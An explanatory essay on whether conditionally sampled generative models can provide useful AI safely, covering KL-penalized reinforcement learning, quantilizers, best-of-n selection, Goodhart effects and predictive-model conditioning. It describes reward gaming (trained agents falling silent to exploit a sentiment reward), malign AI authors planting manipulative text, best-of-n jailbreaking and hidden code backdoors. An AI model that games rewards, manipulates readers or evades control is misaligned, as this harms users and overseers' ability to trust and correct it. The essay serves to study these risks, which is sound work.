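# Whether conditionally sampled generative models can deliver valuable AI without general-purpose risks

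## What the question asks

A generative model is a program that learns the patterns in a large collection of examples, such as photographs, protein structures or sentences, and can then produce new examples of the same kind. People usually supply a condition, such as a caption, a protein's chemical sequence or a question, and the model produces something that fits it. Researchers call this conditional sampling, and image generators and chatbots both use it. Because these systems already do a good deal of useful mental work, some people hope they could deliver much of what the world wants from AI without the dangers of machines that can do almost anything and pursue their own goals. This hope is strongest for systems limited to one field.

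That hope and the main doubt about it both appear in a comment thread on the forum LessWrong, under Zack M. Davis's *Ironing Out the Squiggles* (2024). One participant imagined a critic replying that conditional sampling can obviously do many kinds of useful, paid mental work safely, but that the threat from "true AGI" lies elsewhere. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly a system that matches people across the whole range of mental work.) The participant thought the critic was ultimately right, and added only that the part about sampling hadn't been obvious in 2004.

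The exchange grew out of a passage in the essay about reasons for optimism. Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, had noted that image models make realistic human faces without being told to include nostrils. Language models put English adjectives in the right order without anyone coding the rule. Optimists think a machine might learn human values from data in the same way. A commenter objected that these tasks all amount to drawing one more sample from a familiar distribution, where nobody would expect trouble. According to the thread, the optimists reply that conditional sampling also produces pictures that can't have been in the training set, so it might work for more ambitious tasks too.

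### A condition and a sample

Take a model that has learned the weather of one mountain town from 1,000 days of records: 700 dry, 250 rainy and 50 snowy. With no condition attached, it produces a dry day with probability 0.70, a rainy one with probability 0.25 and a snowy one with probability 0.05. Now add the condition that something fell from the sky. Dry days drop out. Dividing the two remaining probabilities by their total, 0.30, makes them add up to one again, so rain now has probability 0.83 and snow 0.17. The general rule is

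P(outcome given condition) = P(outcome and condition) / P(condition).

Rain is five times as likely as snow before and after conditioning. Conditioning removes some outcomes and rescales the probabilities of the rest, without adding information about weather to the model.

The denominator shows how rare the condition is. A crude way to sample under a condition is to keep drawing days and discard every one that doesn't fit. On average, this takes between three and four draws for a wet day, 20 for a snowy day, and a billion for a one-in-a-billion day. The makers of image generators avoid this by training on pictures paired with captions, so that the model learns directly which pictures go with which words. But no shortcut makes up for missing records. The model of the town has 50 snowy days to learn from. If someone asks for a snowy July day and the records contain none, the answer depends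 entirely on how the model extrapolates.

A language model does the same thing in small steps. Given the prompt and the text so far, it computes a probability for every possible next fragment of text, draws one, adds it and repeats. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its steps.

A model that always returned the likeliest outcome would forecast a dry day every time, which would hardly matter for the weather. Random sampling matters much more for complicated outputs, because the likeliest one can be very unusual. If a coin that lands heads 60 percent of the time is tossed 100 times, the single likeliest sequence is 100 heads, but typical sequences have about 60. The likeliest picture of a dog is peculiar in much the same way. One participant in the thread made this point to play down the novelty of generative models. They argued that plain regression was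 already valuable in 2004, and that conditional sampling is the same idea with the noise it needs when an output has thousands of dimensions. That seems a fair account of the principle, though the participant conceded that people were surprised when neural networks learned to make art.

### Breadth, and manner of use

The question conflates two properties that don't always occur together. One is breadth of competence. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025), a book-length essay against building AGI, defines narrow AI as AI that developers train for a particular task or small set of tasks and must retrain for anything else. A general-purpose system handles a wide range of tasks, including many that nobody trained it for, and can learn new ones while in use.

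The other property is how people use the system. A system sampled on request returns an answer and stops, and the person decides what happens next. An agent chooses a series of actions towards a goal and carries them out. Real systems exist in all four boxes.

| | Sampled on request | Acting towards a goal |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow** | AlphaFold 3, which generates likely shapes for a protein from its sequence | AlphaGo, which chooses moves in order to win at Go |
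| **General-purpose** | ChatGPT as first released, which answered typed prompts with text | Operator, an OpenAI system of 2025 that clicked and typed its way through websites |

The Go program shows that goals aren't dangerous in themselves. It always plays to win and makes moves its programmers couldn't have predicted, but it won't do anything except play Go. Aguirre's distinction is that narrow AI can have unpredictable results while its scope and behaviour stay predictable, whereas general-purpose AI can be unpredictable in all three.

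ChatGPT is hard to classify. Predicting text well takes so many different skills that training a model to do it produces a general system, so Aguirre is right that it's misleading to call language models narrow because their training task is to predict words. A chatbot also isn't a pure sample of human writing, because its developers follow the text prediction with reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely. This shifts the distribution that a user draws from towards answers that scored well. "Sampled" in the table describes how the chatbot works for its user and doesn't guarantee anything about what the model learned in training.

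Going from the left column to the right takes little work. A programmer can pass a chatbot's output to software that carries it out, feed the result back as the next prompt, and repeat. The loop as a whole is an agent, even though each step is still a conditional sample. Aguirre estimated how AI would reach human-level agency, putting 90 percent on combining current models with existing techniques and 5 percent each on scale alone and on new inventions. These are one person's guesses, but they suggest that the safety of a general model used only for sampling depends heavily on what its users choose to build around it.

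*Ironing Out the Squiggles* is mostly about a subtler way that the manner of use can matter. An adversarial example is an input that looks ordinary to people but that a model gets badly wrong, such as a photograph of a bird whose pixels have been changed imperceptibly so that a classifier labels it a bicycle. The essay recounts an experiment by Justin Gilmer and colleagues, who trained a network to tell points on a sphere of radius 1 from points on a surrounding sphere of radius 1.3. After a million training points, the network made no errors on 10 million samples. Yet the boundary it had learned was an ellipsoid with most of its axes wrong, so some points on the spheres were still misclassified. Random sampling almost never finds such points, but a deliberate search would.

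A model can be right nearly every time on natural inputs and still be unsafe for guiding an enormous search through unnatural ones. Davis draws this conclusion about a function that judges whether an action looks good, but it also applies to many systems that nobody would call agents. In the same thread, commenters dispute whether sampling under a sufficiently unlikely condition amounts to such a search.

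How bad this is depends on whether better training can remove the errors, and the essay offers mildly encouraging evidence that it can. Guy Gaziv, Michael Lee and James DiCarlo trained image classifiers to withstand small alterations, then searched for somewhat larger ones that would still change the classifications. These also changed the judgments of people who saw the pictures for up to 0.8 seconds, while random alterations of the same size had no effect on people. The alterations were modest, at most 30 on a scale where two typical photographs from ImageNet, a standard image collection, differ by about 130. The training had made the classifiers respond to images much more as people do, which Davis took as a clue that the problem may be fixable. One commenter was unpersuaded, because this kind of training requires a list of the changes an attacker may make and a correct label for each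 result, and nobody has either for a powerful system searching over actions in the real world.

### Which risks belong to general systems

Three risks apply only, or almost only, to general systems. One is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes in ways they can't readily correct. AlphaGo can't do this in any way that matters, because all it can do is choose moves in a game of Go. Another is the automation of AI research. Aguirre expects that once AI systems match human AI researchers, they will improve their successors fast enough to cause a runaway increase in capability. This risk is less clearly limited to general systems, because AI research is a single field and a system could be good at it without being good at everything. But the system would still need programming, mathematics, planning and wide reading, which is already a broad set of abilities.

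Another risk is that a single general system can be misused in many ways, because it gives whoever holds it competence in many fields. *Keep the Future Human* gives the example of a crime syndicate whose AI hacks, impersonates, spies on and blackmails thousands of victims simultaneously while keeping up with the police.

Other risks come with any powerful tool. It can make mistakes, put people out of work, enrich its owners and be misused within its own field. Narrowness limits the kinds of harm a system can do much more than it limits how severe each harm is. For example, a model that designs useful proteins may well be able to design a toxic one.

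Misuse would also remain a risk even if researchers fully solved alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend). In his talk *Towards Quantitative Safety Guarantees and Alignment*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio warned that other people could still exploit aligned systems for their own purposes and destroy "at least democracy, if not the world". He added that progress on alignment might help prevent this too, if it produced systems that users couldn't trick or retrain into causing harm.

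Aguirre identifies dangerous AI systems by three properties: autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope), and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). He places the danger zone where all three are high, a combination he says only humans now have. Generality and autonomy correspond roughly to the rows and columns of the table above. Including intelligence is useful because a system can then be far better than any person at its task and still fall outside the zone, provided that it is narrow or a person stays in charge of what it does.

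A drawback of the scheme is that a system is outside the zone if it is low on any one of the three properties, so a highly intelligent, highly general model counts as a tool as long as it lacks autonomy. The essay's definition of "Tool AI" includes human-level general-purpose AI, combined with narrow systems and guaranteed control. Such a tool might well be safe from loss of control, but it would still carry the full range of misuse risks, and a programmer could turn it into an agent by running it in a loop. Aguirre lists five ways in which AGI threatens civilization: concentration of power, mass disruption of work and institutions, catastrophes from new weapons, war between states, and runaway AI, of which only the last requires a machine that escapes its operators.

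### How much is being claimed

The weakest version of the claim is that conditional sampling can provide some value safely. Hardly anyone denies this. The critic in the LessWrong thread immediately accepts it, and if regression counts as a forerunner of conditional sampling, the claim was true before deep learning.

A stronger version holds that such systems could supply a large share of AI's value. One reason to believe it is Aguirre's argument that, for nearly any discrete, well-defined task a person can do, developers could probably devise a score and train a narrow system to beat people at it. The strength of this reason depends largely on how much paid work consists of such tasks. Training against a score also differs from learning a distribution and sampling from it. The companies building general systems are betting against this view. On Aguirre's account, they hope to capture a portion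 of the world's $100 trillion of annual output by replacing workers largely or entirely, and a worker's job includes deciding which task to do next.

The main disagreement is over the strongest version of the claim, that tools can provide enough value to make general systems unnecessary. Aguirre comes closest to asserting it. He holds that AI tools can deliver the beneficial technologies people expect from AGI, and that societies can govern the risks of those tools as they govern other powerful technologies. His tools may be general-purpose, so he isn't making the bolder claim that narrow systems would be enough. The leading AI companies take the opposing side. Google DeepMind's stated mission, which Aguirre quotes, is "to solve intelligence, and then use that to solve everything else", which puts general intelligence first instead of building one tool per problem.

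The companies' conduct is weak evidence that tools fall short, since he also argues that they want power and fear that a rival will build AGI first. A firm with those motives would pursue AGI even if tools could do everything its customers needed. The critic in the thread objects instead that showing sampling to be safe and useful does not reduce the danger of AGI as long as somebody is still building it. Further success in generating proteins or pictures would not answer that objection.

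## When sampling under a condition becomes optimization

Conditional sampling and the danger from AGI are mathematically related, although the LessWrong critic treats them as separate subjects. An optimizer that is penalized for departing from a generative model ends up sampling from that model under a kind of condition. If a condition is rare enough, meeting it is as hard as reaching an ambitious goal. So a lot depends on how rare the condition is and whether the model learned anything about the cases that meet it.

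### From a reward to a condition

Let P be the distribution that a generative model has learned, and let u(x) be a score for each possible output x. Somebody wants a new distribution, Q, whose outputs score well without straying too far from P. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(x) log [Q(x) / P(x)].

The ratio Q(x)/P(x) is how many times more likely an output x is under the new distribution Q than under P. KL is the average logarithm of that ratio over outputs drawn from Q. KL is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits.

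The aim is to maximize the average score, minus a charge of β for every nat:

E_Q[u] − β KL(Q‖P).

To find the best Q, define Q\*(x) = P(x) exp(u(x)/β) / Z, where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Rearranging gives u(x) = β log [Q\*(x)/P(x)] + β log Z. Substituting this for u turns the objective into

β log Z − β KL(Q‖Q\*).

Only the KL term depends on Q, and it is zero when Q equals Q\*. The solution is therefore the original distribution with each probability multiplied by exp(u(x)/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one.

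Suppose that in the mountain town from the weather example, snow scores 1 and all other weather scores 0. Setting β to 1 raises the probability of snow from 5 percent to 13 percent. At a β of 0.2 the probability is 89 percent, and at 0.1 it is 99.9 percent. Dry days stay 2.8 times as likely as rainy ones at every value of β. As β shrinks, the result approaches ordinary conditioning on snow.

The same limit exists for any condition C. Give every output that meets C a score of zero and every other output a score of minus infinity. The multiplier is then 1 inside C and 0 outside it, so Q\* is just P(x given C). Each surviving output has become 1/P(C) times as likely, which means that

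KL = −log P(C).

Of all distributions that always satisfy C, the conditional distribution has the smallest KL, so conditioning guarantees a result with the least change to the original distribution. The KL is 1.2 nats for guaranteeing a wet day in the town, 3.0 for snow, and 20.7 for a one-in-a-billion event.

Chatbot developers use this objective to train models on human ratings. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret it as Bayesian inference, the rule for revising beliefs in light of evidence. On their account, the pretrained model is the prior belief, the reward supplies the evidence, and Q\* is the revised belief. Without the KL penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring output. They call this distribution collapse, and it happens even when the reward captures human preferences perfectly.

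Korbak and colleagues also point out that a model's operator can reach a revised distribution without further training. If a chatbot must never swear, its operator can discard every answer that contains a swear word and draw again. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) uses the equivalence in this way to simulate reinforcement learning for "black-box" agents, whose internals the experimenter can't retrain. Researchers still often refer to the result. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives it again and notes that this kind of reinforcement learning preserves the base policy while tilting it towards reward.

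The equivalence holds for the ideal end point of training, which real training only approximates. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that β sets how firmly the model treats the reward as true, but adds that explicit KL penalties often change little in practice compared with stopping training early. A finished chatbot may therefore differ from the distribution the formula describes. Still, the equivalence undermines any argument that sampling is safe simply because it isn't reinforcement learning.

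### How far a condition can raise the risk of harm

Conditioning does come with a guarantee, and the proof takes two steps. Outputs that are harmful and also meet condition C can't be more common than harmful outputs in general, so P(harm and C) ≤ P(harm). Dividing both sides by P(C) gives

P(harm given C) ≤ P(harm) / P(C).

Take a model that produces something harmful once in a million outputs.

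| Probability of the condition | KL, in nats | Highest possible probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 2.3 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6.9 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in a million | 13.8 | 1 |
| 1 in a googol (10^100) | 230 | 1 |

If harm has a one-in-a-million chance without a condition, its chance under the condition is at most one in a million divided by the condition's probability. For a one-in-a-thousand condition, that limit is one in a thousand, which might be acceptable for poems but far too high for drugs. Once the condition is as rare as the harm, the limit reaches 1 and no longer guarantees anything. A one-in-a-googol condition is far past that point, since the formula gives 10^94.

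Harm can remain unlikely even when the guarantee no longer holds. The worst case requires every harmful output to meet the condition. If harm is independent of the condition, its probability stays at one in a million however rare the condition is. For example, a prompt of 100 text fragments with an average surprisal of 3 nats each has a probability of e^−300, which is less than one in a googol. People still mostly get sensible answers to such prompts, because the training data contained plenty of similar text and the prompts are therefore not off-distribution. For a chatbot, it makes more sense to take the prompt as given, measure how often answers to prompts of that kind do harm, and apply the bound only to any selection that comes afterwards.

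Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI alignment, designed a limited optimizer, which she called a quantilizer, that relies on the same bound. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that it starts from a distribution of actions, such as those a person might plausibly take, and ranks them by expected utility. It then picks at random from, say, the top 10 percent instead of taking the best. Being in the top 10 percent is a condition with probability 0.1, so the expected cost is at most 10 times that of the original distribution. For the top 1 percent, it is at most 100 times. The proof for the probability of harm also works for expected cost, as long as no cost is negative. Taylor showed that quantilizing is the best strategy that keeps costs this low.

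The guarantee depends on the base distribution. An old worry about agents that settle for "good enough" is that they might get there by building a maximizer to do the task. A quantilizer avoids this if building one is very unlikely under its base distribution. In a 2019 forum post, *when to use quantilization*, Ryan Carey set out the conditions under which the method works. In the original setting, whatever the score leaves out can only make an action worse. The people who write the score may forget some possible failures, but they shouldn't forget the mistakes they often make themselves.

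MIRI also reports that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. One reason may be that selection compounds across steps. If an agent takes ten actions in a row, each from the top 10 percent, the whole sequence meets a condition that has a one in ten billion chance under the base distribution. A harm that needs all ten steps could therefore be up to ten billion times more likely than under that distribution. Running a mildly selective sampler in a loop can thus produce a strong optimizer, even if no single step selects for a rare output.

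### Drawing n and keeping the best

Best-of-n is a simpler way to select. Draw n samples, score them all and keep the highest. Since the winner must be one of the n draws, no output can become more than n times as likely, so the best of 1,000 obeys the same ceiling on harm as a one-in-a-thousand condition. It strays slightly less from the base model. Its KL is at most

log n − (n−1)/n,

which for 1,000 draws is 5.9 nats, against 6.9 for the condition.

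Researchers had often quoted that formula as the exact KL. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is only an upper bound. Their counterexample amounts to a fair coin with heads scored above tails. Selecting the best of n tosses can at most make heads certain, so the KL never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula keeps growing with n. The formula is nearly exact when the model is unlikely to produce the same output twice in n draws, as with most long texts.

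How much selection can raise scores depends on how the scores are distributed. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) bounds the gain using the tails of the base model's score distribution. If scores are normally distributed, the best of 1,000 draws beats the average by about 3.2 standard deviations, with a KL divergence from the base model of 5.9 nats. No method with the same divergence could gain more than 3.4 standard deviations, so best-of-n is close to optimal for the divergence it uses.

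Filtering does waste computation, since every extra nat multiplies the number of draws by about 2.7, and reaching 30 nats would take tens of trillions of them. This puts a practical limit on how far filtering can optimize. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, because it changes the model until formerly rare outputs come up on the first attempt. The limit also isn't much protection against misuse at modest n. Beirami and colleagues cite work that uses best-of-n for jailbreaking, or getting a model to produce what its developers trained it to refuse.

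### A game that nobody won

The commenters under *Ironing Out the Squiggles* argued about conditions far beyond what filtering can reach. One of them imagined a model trained on pairs of a trajectory (a complete record of what an agent did and what followed) and the reward it earned. If the model has learned the distribution perfectly and is asked for a trajectory with a very high reward, it must return a plan that earns one. That plan would be as good as an optimizer's, even though nobody asked the model to optimize.

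Another participant doubted this. They argued that the request, like asking the weather model for a snowy July day, sets a condition that no training example met, so training hardly constrains the answer. They accepted that decision transformers, which generate actions to fit a requested reward, do something similar in practice, but thought the approach relied mainly on choosing an architecture that happens to generalize well.

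The first commenter replied with the example of someone playing a video game by pressing buttons at random for 20 minutes. The chance of beating even the first mini-boss can easily be less than one in a googol. In a million recordings of such play, the expected number that get past the mini-boss is then less than 10^−94, so a model trained on them has seen only failures. A successful run is on-distribution in that random pressing could produce it, but off-distribution because nothing like it was in the data. The commenter concluded that hard optimization by conditional sampling works in theory but fails in practice, because the model never learns the part of the distribution it would need.

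By then the two mostly agreed. Successful runs are such a small part of the distribution that a model could be completely wrong about them without noticeably raising its average training error. They still disagreed about whether "in theory" should include the assumption that the model has learned the distribution.

The reply works well for random play, but much less well for data that people produced on purpose. In recordings of competent players, beating the first mini-boss is common, and a brilliant game might be one in a thousand. Human writing is likewise the product of a lot of optimization, so a model of it can produce skilled work under mild conditions, where the bound on harm is still useful. The finite-data argument applies when the requested work is far better than anything in the data, and in that case we lose both the promise of high performance and the guarantee of safety.

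Dangerous material may also already be in the data. Another commenter brought up the International Obfuscated C Code Contest, whose entries are deliberately hard to read. A model trained on such code will give some small probability to the next program containing a hidden backdoor. Once it has written the beginning of a backdoor, it will give a high probability to the rest. The commenter expected such outputs to stay uncommon unless the sampling method made them overrepresented. A request that unintentionally favours them would have that effect.

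### A sample and the best-scoring output

Sampling still differs from searching for the highest-scoring output. In a forum exchange from the GPT-3 era, a participant illustrated the difference with a 600-token essay praising a company (tokens are fragments of text). The model could write five essays and a sentiment-measuring program could pick the most positive, or a search could cover every possible 600-token text for the most positive one, with a penalty for texts to which the model assigns low probability. The participant expected the first method to produce a reasonable essay and the second to produce "good good good" repeated to the end. Nobody ran the search, but there is a good mathematical reason to believe the prediction.

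The deduction looks like a KL penalty and isn't one. Written out in full,

−β KL(Q‖P) = β E_Q[log P] + β H(Q),

where H(Q), the entropy, measures how widely Q spreads its probability. The search keeps the charge for improbable texts and leaves out the reward for spread. Suppose there are about e^1200 sensible essays, each with a probability near e^−1200, and that 600 repetitions of "good" have a probability of e^−100. Like the run of 100 heads from the biased coin, the repetitive text is then likelier than any one sensible essay, yet a sampler would practically never produce it. A search for the single best text would choose it immediately.

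Keeping the most positive of five drafts shifts the output distribution by a KL divergence of at most 0.8 nats. It makes the repetitive text at most five times as likely, so that text will still almost never appear. This protection weakens as the condition gets stricter. If the condition is a sentiment score that only degenerate texts can reach, a sampler will return a degenerate text, just as an optimizer would. Another participant in the exchange agreed that extremely improbable conditions might just produce nonsense, but thought that with a more capable model they could have large and robust effects on the world.

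### What a limit on KL leaves open

Developers often rely on a KL penalty to keep reinforcement learning near the base model, but it is a looser constraint than conditioning. Conditioning never multiplies any output's probability by more than 1/P(C), where P(C) is the probability of the condition under the base model. A limit on KL restrains only the average logarithm of the multiplier, so some outputs can still become far more likely. For example, a model could behave as before 99 percent of the time and otherwise produce one particular output that used to have a probability of one in a trillion. That output would now be ten billion times more likely, yet the KL would be only about 0.22 nats. Conditioning with the same KL couldn't make any output more than 1.25 times as likely.

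*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows when this loophole defeats the purpose of the KL penalty. (The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.) The paper treats the score being optimized as true value plus an error, and the answer depends on how quickly large errors become rare. If they become rare more slowly than any exponential curve, the error is heavy-tailed. A policy can then shift a probability of c/t onto outputs that score above t, which raises the average score by about c while the KL shrinks towards zero as t grows. The average score can therefore rise without limit while the KL stays close to zero. If true value is light-tailed, its average stays close to the base model's. In the derivation at the start of this section, Z is infinite for such scores, so the solution Q\* doesn't exist.

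By contrast, if error and value are independent and both light-tailed, and value has no upper limit, relaxing the penalty raises true value without limit. Kwa and colleagues find much the same split, under slightly stronger assumptions, when they drop the KL penalty and instead condition on a score above some threshold. With heavy-tailed error, the outputs that clear a very high threshold are mostly those with an enormous error, and their average true value falls back to that of an unconditioned sample. "Catastrophic" here means that the optimization achieved nothing, and the theorems don't show that its outputs do damage.

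They tested two reward models, a small one and the medium-sized Starling 7B-alpha, and found little sign of heavy tails. Starling's scores for 16,000 texts from a Llama chatbot looked roughly normal, though its scores for 30,000 random token strings were ambiguous. They also searched for strings that Starling would score too highly. Using the best of these 1 percent of the time would have required about 13 nats and raised the average score by less than 0.03.

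That is some comfort, but the favourable theorem also requires the error to be independent of true value, which they think fails in practice. They give an example in which the errors average zero at every level of true value and optimization still gains nothing in the limit. The score is noisy only for middling outputs, so those outputs get the highest scores. Future rewards may also have heavier tails. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, and capping a trading system's reward to fix this would leave the system indifferent to enormous losses.

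The model that a system is kept close to is also a problem. Developers would like the system to stay close to people they trust, but they only have a model of those people. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that the difference between the people and the model could matter enormously in situations the model has never seen, because a careful model can't rule out much about what those people would do there.

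The theorem is about an ideal predictor that assigns weight to every computable explanation of its data, with more weight on shorter programs. For any program that describes how the trusted people act, a slightly longer one describes the same behavior until some unprecedented event occurs, and from then on describes behavior that pursues nearly the highest possible reward. Both programs fit all the data so far equally well. If the addition takes Δ bits, the predictor has to give the longer program at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the shorter one. An agent can therefore wait for the event and then switch to pursuing reward, and its KL divergence from the predictor depends on Δ, not on how long it continues afterwards. This divergence is small when the goal and the event are both simple to describe. More training data hardly helps, because simple things that have never happened before keep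 happening.

In the bound on harm, P(harm) is the probability the model assigns to harm, not the probability that the people it models would cause it. Those people might never do a certain thing, but a cautious model of them can still give it a probability large enough for an optimizer to exploit. The theorem is alarming only if near-maximal reward is itself bad, a claim Cohen and colleagues take from earlier work, and if the agent is capable enough to find strategies that achieve it. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that no real language model is an ideal predictor of this kind.

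They also looked for the same pattern in a real language model, using reinforcement learning to train agents based on Mixtral, an open model, to play a teacher. The reward was the positive sentiment of a simulated student's replies, and the agents had a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for each 256-token conversation. The 20-nat agents learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing back, which the sentiment scorer rated as neutral, worth half the maximum reward. The agents used much of their KL budget on the first few silences, and once the pattern was established, further silence used little. The 10-nat agents did this less reliably.

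A budget of 10 nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000, and the researchers found it implausible that even one in 22,000 real conversations would feature a teacher like this. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it chose the untrained model over the 20-nat agents 89 percent of the time and over the 10-nat agents 85 percent of the time. The experiment supports the claim that optimizers exploit simple patterns that a base model fails to rule out. The theorem also requires that the best strategies for complicated goals be simple, which the experiment doesn't test. A practical lesson is to count KL over a whole conversation, since a small amount per token was enough to derail this one permanently.

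Cohen and colleagues propose a more pessimistic base model. It would give each action the lowest probability that any of its credible explanations assigns to it, and use the remaining probability to ask a person for help. If the truth is among those explanations, a system that stays within a given KL divergence of this model also stays within that divergence of the trusted people. They had no efficient way to compute such a model and couldn't test the idea. The model would also need people on hand, although its requests for help should become rarer. It would give up some of the performance that makes optimization attractive, but they hope for "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman performance".

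## What a general predictive model would predict

The bound on harm depends on how much probability a model gives to harm before anyone sets a condition. For a weather model, that probability concerns only weather. But a model trained on much of the internet has learned about people, companies, wars and AI systems, any of which might be the source of the next text. Under a demanding condition, the model's output depends on which source it gives the highest probability.

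### The simulator and its characters

*Simulators* (2022), an essay from the AI safety company Conjecture, compares a language model to the laws of physics. The laws govern how rocks fall and how people walk to work, but they aren't rocks or people and don't have people's goals. A language model is likewise a rule for continuing text. Depending on the prompt, it can write a smuggler's plans for bribing border guards or the guards' own plans. The essay calls the model a simulator and the characters simulacra.

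On this view, a better predictor needn't produce more skilled or kinder characters. A model trained to predict can simulate agents with any goal and any level of skill, up to its own ability, and those agents can disappear when the scene ends. Training also gives the model no incentive to protect a character or control its own prompt, because during training it never writes the text it is conditioned on.

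It is encouraging that a dangerous goal would come from the prompt, which a careful user can choose. However, a simulated planner's plans work as well as anyone else's if somebody connects the output to tools. The model also fills in any details of the character that the user doesn't specify.

### From a text back to its cause

In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Evan Hubinger, Adam Jermyn and colleagues doubt that a strong model could simulate one author at a time, because what people write depends on what is happening around them. A good predictor has to model both the world and the process that turns events into training data, which they call the model's "camera". For a language model, the camera covers everything from somebody posting a web page to a developer collecting and filtering it.

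A prompt is then an observation made through the camera. The model infers which hidden states of the world would most probably have produced that text, and predicts what the same world would produce next. Suppose the prompt is a report that Hubinger has left the San Francisco Bay Area. A model that has little information about him might infer that he went home to his family, while a model whose training data shows that he grew up in the Bay Area might infer an earthquake.

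Users can choose the observation but not the hidden state that produces it. If a camera is pointed at a diamond in a vault, a user can ask for futures in which the camera still shows the diamond, but these include futures in which a thief has taken it and put a screen displaying its image in front of the lens. Similarly, no prompt can guarantee that an honest and competent scientist wrote the next paragraph.

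Hubinger and colleagues prompted GPT-3.5, a 2022 OpenAI model, with the heading "A full solution to the AI alignment problem". The model continued with an article explaining that no single solution exists, a fair guess at what a page with that title would say. When they labelled the text a technical report from ARC, an alignment research group, the model instead predicted a report that claimed to present a full solution but didn't contain one.

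### When the likeliest author is an AI

An exceptionally strong game of chess in 1990 was almost certainly played by exceptional humans, but by 2022 a strong enough game was almost certainly played by a computer. Research could change in the same way. If a prompt implies work better than any person could produce, the most likely author is an AI, and the model will predict what that AI would write.

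Suppose a model gives a probability of 1 in 10,000 to a malign, superhuman AI already existing. Suppose also that this AI knows what people will ask predictive models for, and plants matching text to manipulate whoever reads the prediction. Someone then requests a complete solution to a problem that has defeated every researcher. If the chance of people writing one is 1 in a million, the malign AI is 100 times as likely as people to be the source.

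| Chance that people would produce the requested text | Probability that the malign AI is the source |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50% |
| 1 in a million | 99% |

These are the highest values the bound on harm allows. Here an adversary has a reason to bring about that worst case, which had looked like a mathematical extreme.

This can matter even if the model isn't superhuman and has never seen text by a malign AI. Hubinger and colleagues point out that it would be unwise to trust a person who was doing their best to write what such an AI would write. Still, a simulated manipulator can't be more skilful than the model simulating it, so the danger from a weak model is limited. The model might also predict something more ordinary, since a page claiming to solve a famous problem is usually a joke, a story or a mistake. Users would have to rule these out by adding evidence, such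 as endorsements from experts, but each addition also makes it less probable that a human wrote the page.

There is a little evidence that models make this kind of inference. GPT-3.5 ended an article about the future of AI by stating that "an AI writer" had written it. Hubinger and colleagues found this concerning, but noted that fine-tuning (further training after the main run) might have biased the model towards describing itself as an AI.

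### Keeping the author human

One remedy is to describe a world in which powerful AI is unlikely. The prompt might include news that a disaster has destroyed the world's chip factories, or that a nuclear war has halted AI development but left some safety researchers alive to carry on for decades. This makes it less likely that someone later builds a dangerous AI, but it can't rule out that one already exists and has faked the news, so the risk can't fall below the 1 in 10,000 in the example.

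Training only on older text would lower the minimum risk that the model predicts a malign AI's writing, but it would exclude a great deal of data. Developers could also remove AI-written text from the training data, but a malign AI might persuade people to write text that serves its goals. Users could instead prompt the model with a description of a world in which developers build AI safely, but they would need to know what safe development involves.

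Another approach is to divide a project into pieces that people could plausibly complete, and run the model on each one separately. Hubinger and colleagues warn against feeding one result into the next run, because a year's research appearing overnight is itself suspicious. The risks also add up over many runs. If each run has a 1 percent chance of predicting a malign AI, 100 runs will produce one such prediction on average.

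The simplest remedy is for users to stop raising their demands once the results stop improving, because requests beyond a model's ability make it more likely to predict an AI author and don't improve the answer. At best, this approach could produce what a group of highly capable people could achieve in perfect conditions over perhaps five years.

Below that ceiling, Hubinger and colleagues considered careful conditioning the "safest known way" to get human-level and slightly superhuman abilities out of language models. They were comparing it with the alternatives known in January 2023, and they called some of the remaining problems "potentially fatal". They also acknowledged that, without effective remedies, asking a model for research from the future is safe only if that future is unlikely to contain misaligned AI, in which case the research is less urgently needed.

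### Predictions that influence what they predict

Some hazards remain even when the predicted author is human. Suppose investors use a model to forecast a share price, and the model takes account of their reaction. If it predicts a fall, they sell, and the price falls. If it had predicted a rise, that might have come true too. When more than one prediction would come true if made, accuracy alone doesn't determine which one the model gives.

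Hubinger and colleagues worry that a model might favour whichever prediction would make the world easiest to predict. Such worlds aren't generally good, since, as they observe, dead people are more predictable than living ones. Ordinary training neither rewards nor discourages this, because the model's own predictions never influenced the text it learned from.

A possible remedy is to commit in advance to ignoring the prediction if a random number generator gives a certain result, then ask the model what happens in that case. Nobody would read the prediction in that case, so it couldn't influence people. But other AI systems might anticipate the prediction and act on it anyway. Hubinger and colleagues therefore concluded that the predicted world should contain no powerful AI at all, which is harder to arrange than a world without malign AI.

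A model can also end up predicting itself, because a chatbot's earlier output becomes part of the text it conditions on. If the model recognizes that output as its own, it is predicting what it will write next, and any continuation it produces is correct. This would make the model useless for almost any task, so developers have a commercial reason to fix it.

The hardest of these problems to address with a prompt is called anthropic capture. A model might give some probability to its training data having come from a simulation run by a future AI. That AI could then steer the model's predictions by choosing what happens in the simulation. Anything a prompt describes could also appear in the simulation, so no prompt can rule out the simulation. To avoid this, the model would need a fixed understanding of its camera as a real process that collects data in the physical world.

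### Whether training produces a predictor

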